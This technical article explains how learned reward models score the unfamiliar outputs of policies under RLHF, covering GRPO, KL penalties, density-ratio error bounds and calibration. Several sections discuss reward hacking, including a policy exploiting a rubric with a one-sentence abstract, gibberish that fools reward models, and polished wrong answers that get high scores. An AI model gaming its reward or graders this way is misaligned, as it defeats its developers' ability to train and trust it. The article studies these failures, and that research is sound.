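# How reward models judge the unfamiliar outputs of early and exploratory policies

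## How a policy is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more frequent. Atari games have a built-in score. Nobody has a reliable rule for scoring the helpfulness of an answer, the quality of a summary or the tidiness of a kitchen table, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on a limited set of rated examples. The reward model then has to score whatever the policy produces, including clumsy early attempts, random experiments and strategies that no rater ever saw. Its mistakes on these outputs do more damage than ordinary prediction errors because the policy learns from them.

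The policy is the model being trained, and it defines a probability distribution over outputs given an input. A language model takes a prompt and produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A simulated robot's policy takes a sensor reading and produces a set of forces on the robot's joints. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) separate learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's role, from learning how to achieve it, which is the policy's. A practical reason they give for this separation is that reinforcement learning can take weeks of real-time play to master one Atari game, and no person could rate every move.

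### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training loop for Atari games and simulated robots in which three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard algorithm updates it to collect more predicted reward. Software selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of that behaviour, and a person picks the better clip in each pair. The reward model trains on all the choices so far, and the updated version then scores the policy's behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, and the reward model's score was the only signal for the rest.

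For language models, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the same loop as three steps, repeated as needed: collect feedback on a model's outputs, fit a reward model to the feedback, and optimize the policy against the reward model.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. At each step, the training program drew 32 problems and sampled eight solutions to each from the current policy (on-policy samples). The reward model scored all 256 solutions, and the algorithm used the scores to update the policy before the next step. After 100 steps, the reward model had scored 25,600 solutions, all but the first 256 from versions of the policy that training had already changed.

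A reward model usually learns from rated outputs of an earlier policy. In Christiano and colleagues' robot and Atari tasks, the first clips came from a network with random weights, so the earliest comparisons were between examples of untrained behavior. In the Atari tasks, they also trained the reward model for 200 epochs before the policy's first update, to lower the risk that the policy would learn something bad from an untrained reward model and never recover. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) also starts with a random policy in its control tasks, and a person or a program labels randomly selected pairs of clips.

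A language model has already learned to write fluently from large amounts of text before raters compare its responses. The labels don't have to come from people. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used a rule that judges whether answers are correct to label the reward model's training data.

A policy also has to vary its behaviour, which is called exploration, so that the scores can be used to distinguish better behaviour from worse. In control tasks, much of this variation comes from the random starting weights and from randomness in the choice of actions. Christiano and colleagues had to tune an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping those choices random, because their algorithm could explore too little when the reward model kept changing. In language models, the main control is the sampling temperature $T$. The network gives each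 candidate token a number $z_i$, and the sampler picks token $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. Suppose there are two candidates whose numbers differ by 2. The less likely token comes up about 12% of the time at temperature 1.0, which Agnihotri and Kapoor used in training, and about 3% of the time at 0.6, which they used for evaluation. This difference accumulates over the hundreds of tokens in a response, so the reward model receives more odd responses at a higher temperature.

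### How comparisons become scores

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores. The training algorithm still needs a number for each output. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

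$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. The optimizer changes the reward model's weights to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95, however wide the gap.

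Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5, but the gap is still 1.5, so the probability is still 0.82 and the loss is unchanged. Training on comparisons therefore determines only the differences between the scores of outputs that raters compared. Christiano and colleagues called the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and rescaled them to a mean of zero and a constant spread before using them.

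With language models, the comparisons leave more than one arbitrary constant undetermined. Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt can shift up or down separately. A response that scores 5 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 3 on another, so Agnihotri and Kapoor treat Bradley-Terry scores as meaningful only within a prompt. Even within a prompt, if raters compared A with B and C with D but neither A nor B with C or D, the labels don't determine whether A beats C. If an output E resembles nothing in any comparison, the labels don't directly constrain its score, but the network still produces one by extrapolation.

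### How scores become an update

The policy update needs a baseline, since a reward of 0.7 is good news if the policy usually gets 0.3 and bad news if it usually gets 0.9. The advantage is an output's reward relative to such a baseline. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a separate network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ outputs to the same prompt and uses the group's own mean:

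$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four outputs receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, with division by the group size as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is about 0.433. The rewarded output gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and the other three get −0.25/0.433, about −0.58 each. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by the group size minus one gives +1.5 and −0.5 for the same rewards.

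The algorithm assigns each output's advantage to all of its tokens, then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single batch can change these probabilities. With a limit of 20%, for example, the algorithm stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability reaches 1.2 times its value when the policy sampled the token. These calculations are the same whether or not the reward was right. If the output with reward 1 was wrong and one of the others was correct, the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58.

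Subtracting the group mean removes any constant that the reward model adds to all scores on a prompt. Bradley-Terry training leaves this constant undetermined, so it is useful that it doesn't affect GRPO's updates. *DeepSeekMath* notes that group-relative advantages suit reward models because those models are trained on comparisons. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, ignoring a tiny constant that some implementations add to avoid division by zero, so a difference that may be pure noise in the reward model produces a full-sized update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias with right-or-wrong rewards, which makes advantages larger on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A correct answer gets about +2.65 if it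 is the only one in a group of eight, but +1 if four of the eight are correct.

Some developers leave out the division and use only the difference from the group mean. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this, and so does the agent training in *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large Chinese language model. The advantages in the worked example are then +0.75 and −0.25, and a reward gap of 0.01 stays small. With or without the division, if all outputs in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

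### The KL penalty

A policy that follows the advantages for long enough can drift far from the outputs on which the reward model trained. The usual brake is a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy $\pi_\theta$ and a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

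Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an output. The divergence measures how much more likely, on average, outputs sampled from the current policy are under that policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows large when the current policy often produces outputs that the reference would almost never produce. Those outputs are the least likely to have appeared in the reward model's training data.

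In PPO, developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward itself:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.04, the penalty subtracts 0.04 × ln 10, or about 0.09, from the reward of an output that has become ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference. Its stated purpose in PPO is to limit overoptimization, which means training past the point where the true reward falls as the reward-model score rises. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, applies the penalty in the training objective instead of the reward.

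A high enough score from the reward model can still outweigh the penalty for a departure, and the formula doesn't measure whether the departure was an improvement. The penalty's strength also varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04 and Agnihotri and Kapoor used 0.001, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops the term and takes its reward from a rule-based checker. Dropping it is easier to defend with a checker than with a learned score, because a rule for comparing final answers was never fitted to a particular policy's outputs.

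### Where the reward comes from

The reward models described so far are scalar reward models. Each is a network, usually a language model with a modified last layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Scalar reward models are fast and work on any topic, but they return no reasons for the number.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares responses, often after writing out its reasoning. Some judges are ordinary models with a suitable prompt, and others have been trained further for the job. Papers tend to call the latter generative reward models. Many judges use a rubric, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as a set of explicit criteria for quality. The judge assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a single reward. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, describes a robotics equivalent of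 the LLM judge called GVL. In GVL, a vision-language model reads the instruction and the frames of an attempt, reasons about them, and returns a reward for every time step, with no training on the task.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges against a known reward and found that both compared descriptions more accurately than they scored them. The stronger judge was the worse scorer. It gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half the pairs within a checkpoint tied, whereas its rankings almost never produced ties.

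A process reward model scores the steps of a response, either in addition to its end or instead of it. *DeepSeekMath* tried a version in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end at or after it. If three steps have normalized rewards of +0.5, −1.0 and +0.2, tokens in the first step get −0.3, tokens in the second −0.8 and tokens in the third +0.2. The second step's negative reward lowers the advantage of tokens in the first two steps but doesn't affect tokens in the third.

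A verifier marks an output right or wrong. It may compare the final answer with a key, run the code against tests, or use a model to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Verifiers are the most dependable source of reward when they are available, but they can misjudge some outputs. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions that a mathematical answer can be written in many equivalent ways, which a rigid rule can fail to match. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), model-based verifiers for science and mathematics beat a standard rule-based checker by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps.

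Technical reports from 2026 show developers mixing these sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases on tasks that allow them. On other tasks, the policy itself replaces the scalar reward model and grades responses against a rubric. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to write and grade responses together. According to the report, this design gives robust scores with only a small set of human annotations. Because the policy is also the scorer, the scorer changes during the run, and its errors can change too.

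*GLM-5* uses rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. Rules cover whatever developers can state exactly. Its report describes outcome reward models, which score the finished response, as steady and efficient but easier to exploit through superficial patterns, and generative ones as harder to exploit but noisier. On tasks without a checkable result, *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a generative reward model to compare each response with a fixed reference answer. It uses a rubric-based judge for research reports. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent, combines the scores of a rubric judge and a rule-based verifier at 9 to 1, each with a maximum of 25. If this is a weighted average, the verifier can change the reward by at most 2.5 points, a small influence for what the report describes as an objective anchor. Agnihotri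 and Kapoor add that Kimi K2 relies on pairwise self-critique against a rubric, and that its successor, Kimi K3, uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks candidates in a tournament.

The plain scalar model has become less common in these reports, though Agnihotri and Kapoor still call it the default in the wider field. Training on comparisons has persisted more. The generative reward model in *Step 3.5 Flash* trains on preference pairs with a loss much like the scalar model's. It is harder to establish how any of these judges behave on unfamiliar outputs. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes production practices as often only partially documented, and Agnihotri and Kapoor found no report on whether the DeepSeek or Kimi judges are calibrated, meaning whether their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

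### Experiments with a known true reward

In ordinary use, nobody can say how wrong a reward model is on a given output, because the true reward (the score the designer intends) isn't written down anywhere. To measure the error, researchers choose tasks where they know the true reward and hide it from the policy.

Christiano and colleagues compared learned rewards with the games' and simulators' own reward functions. A program replaced the human rater and always chose the clip with the higher real reward. The policy trained only on the reward model's estimates, and the researchers plotted its progress in real reward. On the simulated robots, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons, the learned reward worked slightly better than the real one, perhaps because it also assigned reward to behaviour that tends to lead to reward later. A difference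 between the learned and real rewards is therefore not always harmful.

In mathematics, an answer key can serve the same purpose. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked every sampled solution against the key in all their runs but gave the result zero weight in the reward, except in one run that trained on the key itself. Each solution therefore had both a learned score and a mark from the key, which could be compared at any point in training. The run trained on the key served as a ceiling, and a run with random rewards served as a floor. The policy's MATH500 score rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the learned reward and to 76.9% with the key, while random rewards added 0.65 points.

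Open-ended writing has no game score or answer key, so experimenters treat the judgments of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They use it to label comparisons, train a smaller reward model on those labels, and then train the policy against the smaller model. During policy training, they also score the policy's outputs with the gold model to measure how far the smaller model departs from it. This method can't detect an error that both models make on a strange output.

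Even a hand-written reward function can be a poor standard of accuracy. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* attributes much of its judges' apparent inaccuracy to a mismatch between the goal they were given and the details of the reward function. The judges' preferences were often reasonable but were scored as errors because they disagreed with the function.

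## What makes an output unfamiliar to a reward model

An output is unfamiliar to a reward model if outputs like it were rare or absent in the model's training data. Unfamiliarity therefore depends on the dataset as well as the output. A limerick is unfamiliar to a reward model trained only on ratings of news summaries, but not to one trained on light verse. A simulated robot's fall is familiar to a reward model whose first comparisons came from a random policy, but it may be unfamiliar to one trained on clips of competent walking. Unfamiliarity does not depend on the output's quality or on how odd it looks to a person.

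Nearly every possible output is absent from a reward model's training data. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) define two coverage ratios: the share of all possible prompts that have received feedback, and the share of all possible outputs to those prompts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size they mention for one model, allows about $10^{45}$ outputs of just ten tokens, so both ratios are close to zero for any dataset anyone could collect. They conclude that many reward functions fit the same ratings perfectly and that almost all of them are wrong elsewhere. The problem is less severe than this count suggests, because training doesn't choose among these functions at random. A reward model built from a language model already represents paraphrases of a sentence in similar ways, so it tends to give them similar scores even if only one was in the data.

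A graded measure is more useful than presence or absence. If a kind of output makes up 0.1% of the reward model's training data and 10% of the policy's samples, its density ratio is 100. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, treat both the data and the policy's samples as distributions over pairs of a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. The ratio for a pair is then

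$$w(x, y) = \frac{\rho(x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\rho_{\text{data}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts in policy training, $\rho_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of prompts that raters saw, and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the policy, or mixture of policies, that wrote the rated outputs. A pair can have a high ratio because the prompt is unusual, because the response is, or both. A policy that has never changed can still produce unfamiliar pairs if it starts to receive medical questions and the raters saw only recipes.

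Statisticians call this covariate shift if only the frequency of the inputs changes and the right label for each input stays the same. In practice, other things often change too. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on preference datasets they weren't trained on. The datasets differed in the length of prompts and responses, in which models wrote the responses, and in what the annotators were supposed to reward. For example, one safety dataset contrasts safer with less safe responses, while another applies a set of responsible-AI criteria. The paper therefore doesn't attribute the loss of accuracy to any single cause. A change in the annotators' instructions also isn't covariate shift, since the same response can now deserve a different label.

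### Noise, novelty and exploitation

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, which is 10,000, and all the rated solutions used the formula for an arithmetic series. The policy then produces three responses unlike any in the data. The first is noise, a response sampled at a high temperature that breaks off into repeated digits and scraps of code. The second is novelty, a correct solution by a method the raters never saw. It arranges the odd numbers as L-shaped layers of dots, shows that 100 layers form a 100-by-100 square, and answers 10,000. The third has neat headings and a paragraph about double-checking, but answers 9,900. It is exploitation if the reward model gives it a high score because polished solutions in the data were usually right.

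The garbled response, the dot argument and the polished wrong answer could be equally rare in the training data, say one in ten million. A detector that measured only rarity would then give all three the same reading, although their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. If the reward model gave 0.5 to both the garbled response and the dot argument, it would over-score the first by 0.5 and under-score the second by 0.5. If it gave the polished wrong answer 0.9, it would over-score that by 0.9. Rarity is a reason to doubt a score, but it doesn't indicate whether the score is too high or too low.

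The labels can overlap, because exploitation depends on an output's score while noise and novelty depend only on the output itself. For example, garbled text that scores well is both noise and exploitation. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a leading reward model gave random token strings an average score of −3.4, compared with +17.5 for reference answers, but gave some other gibberish higher scores than the reference answers.

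*ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes a policy that exploited its rubric during training. The policy had to write scientific abstracts that matched a list of attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the sample size. It produced a single sentence that mentioned or implied every attribute and scored 8 out of 8. This score was far too high, because no reader would accept the sentence as an abstract. The judgment on each criterion was correct, but no criterion covered length, detail or style. A policy can therefore exploit what a rubric omits, even when the grader makes no mistake on any criterion.

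Under-scored novelty is harder to detect because a rejected correct solution looks like any other rejection unless someone checks it. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts two ways of rejecting a solution. If a program finds that a timetable puts two classes in one room, the timetable is invalid however the policy produced it. But a language model that searches a solution for errors may reject valid work. The paper argues that such mistakes can happen but doesn't use that argument to estimate how often they affect unusual methods.

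Which category an output belongs to also depends on what the designer wants. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, says that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. If only the final answer matters, rewarding the same response is correct. The review adds that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid a verifier's mistakes only if they follow a pattern. A scorer that occasionally misreads a dot argument adds noise to training, while one that rejects every dot argument consistently pushes the policy to stop producing them.

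### How far the error can grow

The density ratio leads to a limit on how wrong the rewards can be, on average, for a changed policy. Let $e(x, y)$ be the learned reward minus the true reward. The mean absolute error on the policy's samples is an average over the training data in which each pair counts $w$ times:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[|e|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[w\,|e|\big]$$

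The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Applied to $w$ and $|e|$, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[w^2\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e^2\big]}$$

The first factor is the square root of the density ratio's second moment, which equals 1 if the policy's samples are distributed like the data and grows as they diverge. The second is the reward model's root mean squared error on its training distribution. Tang and colleagues use the same step to bound the gap between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward. This gap can't be larger than the mean absolute error.

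With a training error of 0.1 and a second moment of 100, the bound is 0.1 × √100 = 1.0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1.0 anyway, so the bound adds no information.

A policy can reach a second moment of 100 simply by producing only one kind of output, in its usual variety, if that kind made up 1% of the data. The ratio is then 100 on that 1% and zero elsewhere, so its second moment is 0.01 × 100² = 100. The bound's worst case can also happen. Suppose the reward model is perfect on 99% of the data and off by a full point on the remaining 1%. Its root mean squared error is only $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.1, but if the policy moves entirely into that 1%, every reward it receives is wrong by a full point. If the reward model were instead off by 0.1 everywhere, the same move would leave the error at 0.1. The bound is the same in both cases because it accounts for the average size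 of the error but not where the error occurs.

Tang and colleagues also split the first factor into a part for prompts and a part for responses. If the prompt part is 2 and the response part is 5, the combined factor is at most 10. They define the response part by the worst prompt, so a policy that has changed drastically on one kind of question can make the bound useless even if it has barely changed on the rest.

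The formula also indicates why fresh data would help. If 10% of the rated outputs came from the current policy, on the same prompts, the ratio could not exceed 10. The second moment would then be at most 10, and with a training error of 0.1, the mean error would be at most 0.32.

Two problems limit the bound's practical use. First, the ratio is defined only if the data gives some probability to everything the policy produces. Language models meet this condition in theory because their output layer gives every token a probability above zero, but the ratio can still be extremely large. Second, the formula requires the training error to be measured as a distance from the true reward, which developers can't do because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. The bound is more useful for explaining how a small average error can become a large one than for calculating the error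 during a run.

### Why more of the same data may not help

The bound is a product, so it would vanish if more comparisons could bring the training error to zero. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that they generally can't, and that a reward model can go wrong on a changed policy even with unlimited data. The argument has four premises:

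1. The reward model trains on comparisons between outputs of the starting policy.
2. With unlimited comparisons, training finds the function with the lowest average loss on the starting policy's outputs, among all the functions that the reward model's network can represent.
3. The true reward isn't one of those functions. Every available reward model is therefore wrong somewhere, and the best fit depends on which outputs are common in the data.
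4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and every later update relies on scores for the changed policy's outputs.

Write $\theta^{\circ}$ for the reward model that fits the old outputs best and $\theta^{*}$ for the one that would fit the new outputs best. By definition, the loss on the new outputs satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta^{\circ}) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta^{*})$$

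The two sides are certain to be equal only while the policy is unchanged, typically for the first update. After that, the estimated direction of improvement is generally wrong, and more comparisons from the starting policy don't average out the error. Training may never reach the best policy.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose the true reward of a summary depends only on its length $x$, in hundreds of words, and equals $2x - x^2$. It rises to 1 at 100 words and falls to 0 at 200. The reward model can represent only straight lines, and the starting policy writes summaries of 0 to 100 words, with all lengths equally likely. The best straight line by least squares is $x + \tfrac{1}{6}$, which is off by at most 0.17 in that range. Because the line keeps rising, the policy learns to write longer summaries. At 200 words the learned reward is 2.17, but the true reward is 0. More ratings of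 summaries in the original range would not change this line's slope. The best line for summaries of 100 to 200 words is $\tfrac{13}{6} - x$, which slopes down.

If the reward model can also represent parabolas, the third premise fails and the conclusion no longer follows. Three exact ratings at different lengths below 100 words determine the whole curve, including its value at 200. In general, if the model can represent the true reward, no other function has a lower expected loss on any policy's outputs, so the old data and the new data have the same best fit. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this result to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, and *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) also distinguishes between models that can represent the true function and models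 that can't.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) goes further. For a large set of problems in which the model class contains the truth, it proves that maximum likelihood, the principle behind the Bradley-Terry loss, is as efficient as any method can be, even if the density ratio has no upper limit. The remaining error on the new distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to

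$$\frac{\text{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much information one example from the old or the new distribution carries about the model's parameters. With a single parameter, if an old example carries a hundredth of the information of a new one, the numerator is 100, and the developer needs about 100 times as much data for the same accuracy. Unfamiliar outputs then require much more data, but enough data can still make the reward model accurate on them.

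It isn't clear which case describes a real reward model. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the human reward is generally outside the class. Chaudhari and colleagues give one reason to agree. Raters differ, and a model that returns a single number can't represent a spread of opinions, however large its network. But a very large network might come close enough to the truth for the third premise to matter little. The problem would then be that many of its possible settings fit the old comparisons about equally well. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* notes a lack of systematic studies of misspecified models with very many parameters, and most reward models would be in that group if the third premise holds.

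The argument also doesn't establish how large the error will be. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the argument with a policy that picks points on a plane, a bumpy true reward, and a reward network with only four hidden units, which is too small to reproduce the bumps. The reward model accurately ranked pairs from the starting policy but lost accuracy as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining on the same comparisons, with more weight on those the new policy would likely produce, restored accuracy near the new policy. They chose a network that satisfies the third premise, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in a large language model.

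### Do language-model policies start close enough?

Language-model training seems to avoid most of this at first. In the standard recipe, the rated responses come from the same model that reinforcement learning then trains. If the prompts match too, every density ratio is 1 at the first update, and the bound equals the training error. The KL penalty then penalizes the policy for moving away from that model. A robot policy that starts from random weights is worse off if its reward model is reused from an earlier run and was trained mostly on competent attempts.

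Agnihotri and Kapoor have evidence that a reward can stay accurate while a policy changes, even without rated outputs from that policy. In their mathematics runs, neither judge was calibrated on the policy's answers. The average reward from their calibrated judge stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, and the ordinary judge under-scored correct answers about twice as much. The policy found nothing to exploit, but the runs were short and the answers were easy to check. The policy's accuracy also rose by less than five points, so its answers may not have changed much.

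Closeness at the start can also disappear quickly. Suppose that at each token the starting policy chooses between two options with equal probability, and the trained policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The second moment for one token is 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8², or 1.04. If the tokens are independent, these factors multiply, and the second moment passes 100 after 118 tokens, about a paragraph of text. The KL divergence is then only about 2.4. Many of the changes might be harmless, such as a preference for one synonym over another, but the bound counts them like any other change.

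Some language-model policies start far from the target outputs. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to write formal models of business processes. Some runs started from a version already trained on examples of the task, and another started from the general-purpose version. The general-purpose version's samples were uniformly poor, and the paper concludes that ranking them against each other produced mostly noise. Its score for correct syntax settled at 0.664, well below even the worst run that started from the version trained on examples. Its score for simplicity reached a reasonable 0.885, so the distance from the target hurt only some aspects of the output. The paper attributes the noise to a lack of useful differences between samples, an explanation that doesn't require the scorer to have misjudged any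 of them.

Developers can also lose the initial closeness by picking a ready-made reward model with a high benchmark score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *RewardBench 2*. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must give its highest score to the one good response among four. They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, on prompts from Tulu's own preference data. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. In a separate best-of-16 test, each reward model chose the best of 16 responses to a prompt.

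| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Policy score after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built from Tulu, with Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, with only another dataset (Skywork) | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

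The reward models with the highest benchmark scores raised the policy's average by 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the matched ones raised it by 5.4 to 6.6. A matched reward model that scored only 49.8 on the benchmark took the policy to 60.2. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker KL penalty. But matching wasn't enough, because the worst of the deliberately bad reward models brought the policy down to 38.0.

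The mismatch was mild by ordinary standards, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and the PPO runs included only reward models with Tulu's tokenizer.

Rarity in the training data doesn't fully explain the Llama-based result. One of the three Llama-based reward models trained on the same preference data as six of the nine matched ones, so the density ratios were the same. All three were also the best at best-of-16, where the responses came from the model that PPO started from. They could evidently rank the starting policy's outputs, and the problem appeared only once training began to change the policy. Networks with different starting weights may plausibly extrapolate differently from the same comparisons. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank responses from their own model family somewhat higher than other reward models do, but they didn't test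 whether this tendency caused the poor PPO results.

The Skywork result is closer to ordinary covariate shift. The reward models trained on both datasets took the policy to between 59.8 and 60.4, while the two that never saw Tulu's data gave smaller gains. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, but the datasets also differ in their responses and labels, and two reward models are a small sample.

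A mismatch doesn't always prevent progress. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger policy, with each of seven reward models, including several from other model families. Its score on AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language responses, rose every time, from 6.76 to between 6.81 and 7.12. The smallest gain is slight, and there was no matched group for comparison. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

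## Calibration and how it changes on unfamiliar responses

A reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses would be easier to limit if its confidence fell along with its accuracy, because training could then give low-confidence scores less weight. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For a reward model trained on comparisons, confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response it scores higher is the better one. A gap of 1.5 between two scores gives a confidence of 0.82, and the model is calibrated at that confidence if it picks the better response in 82% of pairs with that gap.

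### How researchers measure calibration

A single pair can't reveal whether 0.82 was the right confidence, since the choice was either correct or incorrect. Researchers therefore sort many predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number, $\text{conf}_b$ is the bin's average confidence, and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of its predictions that were right.

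Suppose one bin holds 100 pairs at confidence 0.9, and the reward model judged 70 of them correctly, a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy. If the whole test has 1,000 pairs and the other 900 show no gap, the expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A low ECE can therefore hide a severe error on a small group of responses, and unfamiliar responses are usually a small group in a test set.

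Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose the model judges 50 familiar pairs with 90% accuracy and 50 unfamiliar pairs with 50% accuracy, all at confidence 0.7. The bin's accuracy is 70% and its gap is zero, although the confidence is 0.2 too low for the familiar pairs and 0.2 too high for the unfamiliar ones.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model judged the pair correctly and 0 if it didn't. For the 100 pairs at confidence 0.9, the score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. At a confidence of 0.7, which matches the accuracy, it would be 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between confidence and accuracy. The other 0.21 remains because the model gave the same confidence to the 70 pairs it judged correctly and the 30 it didn't.

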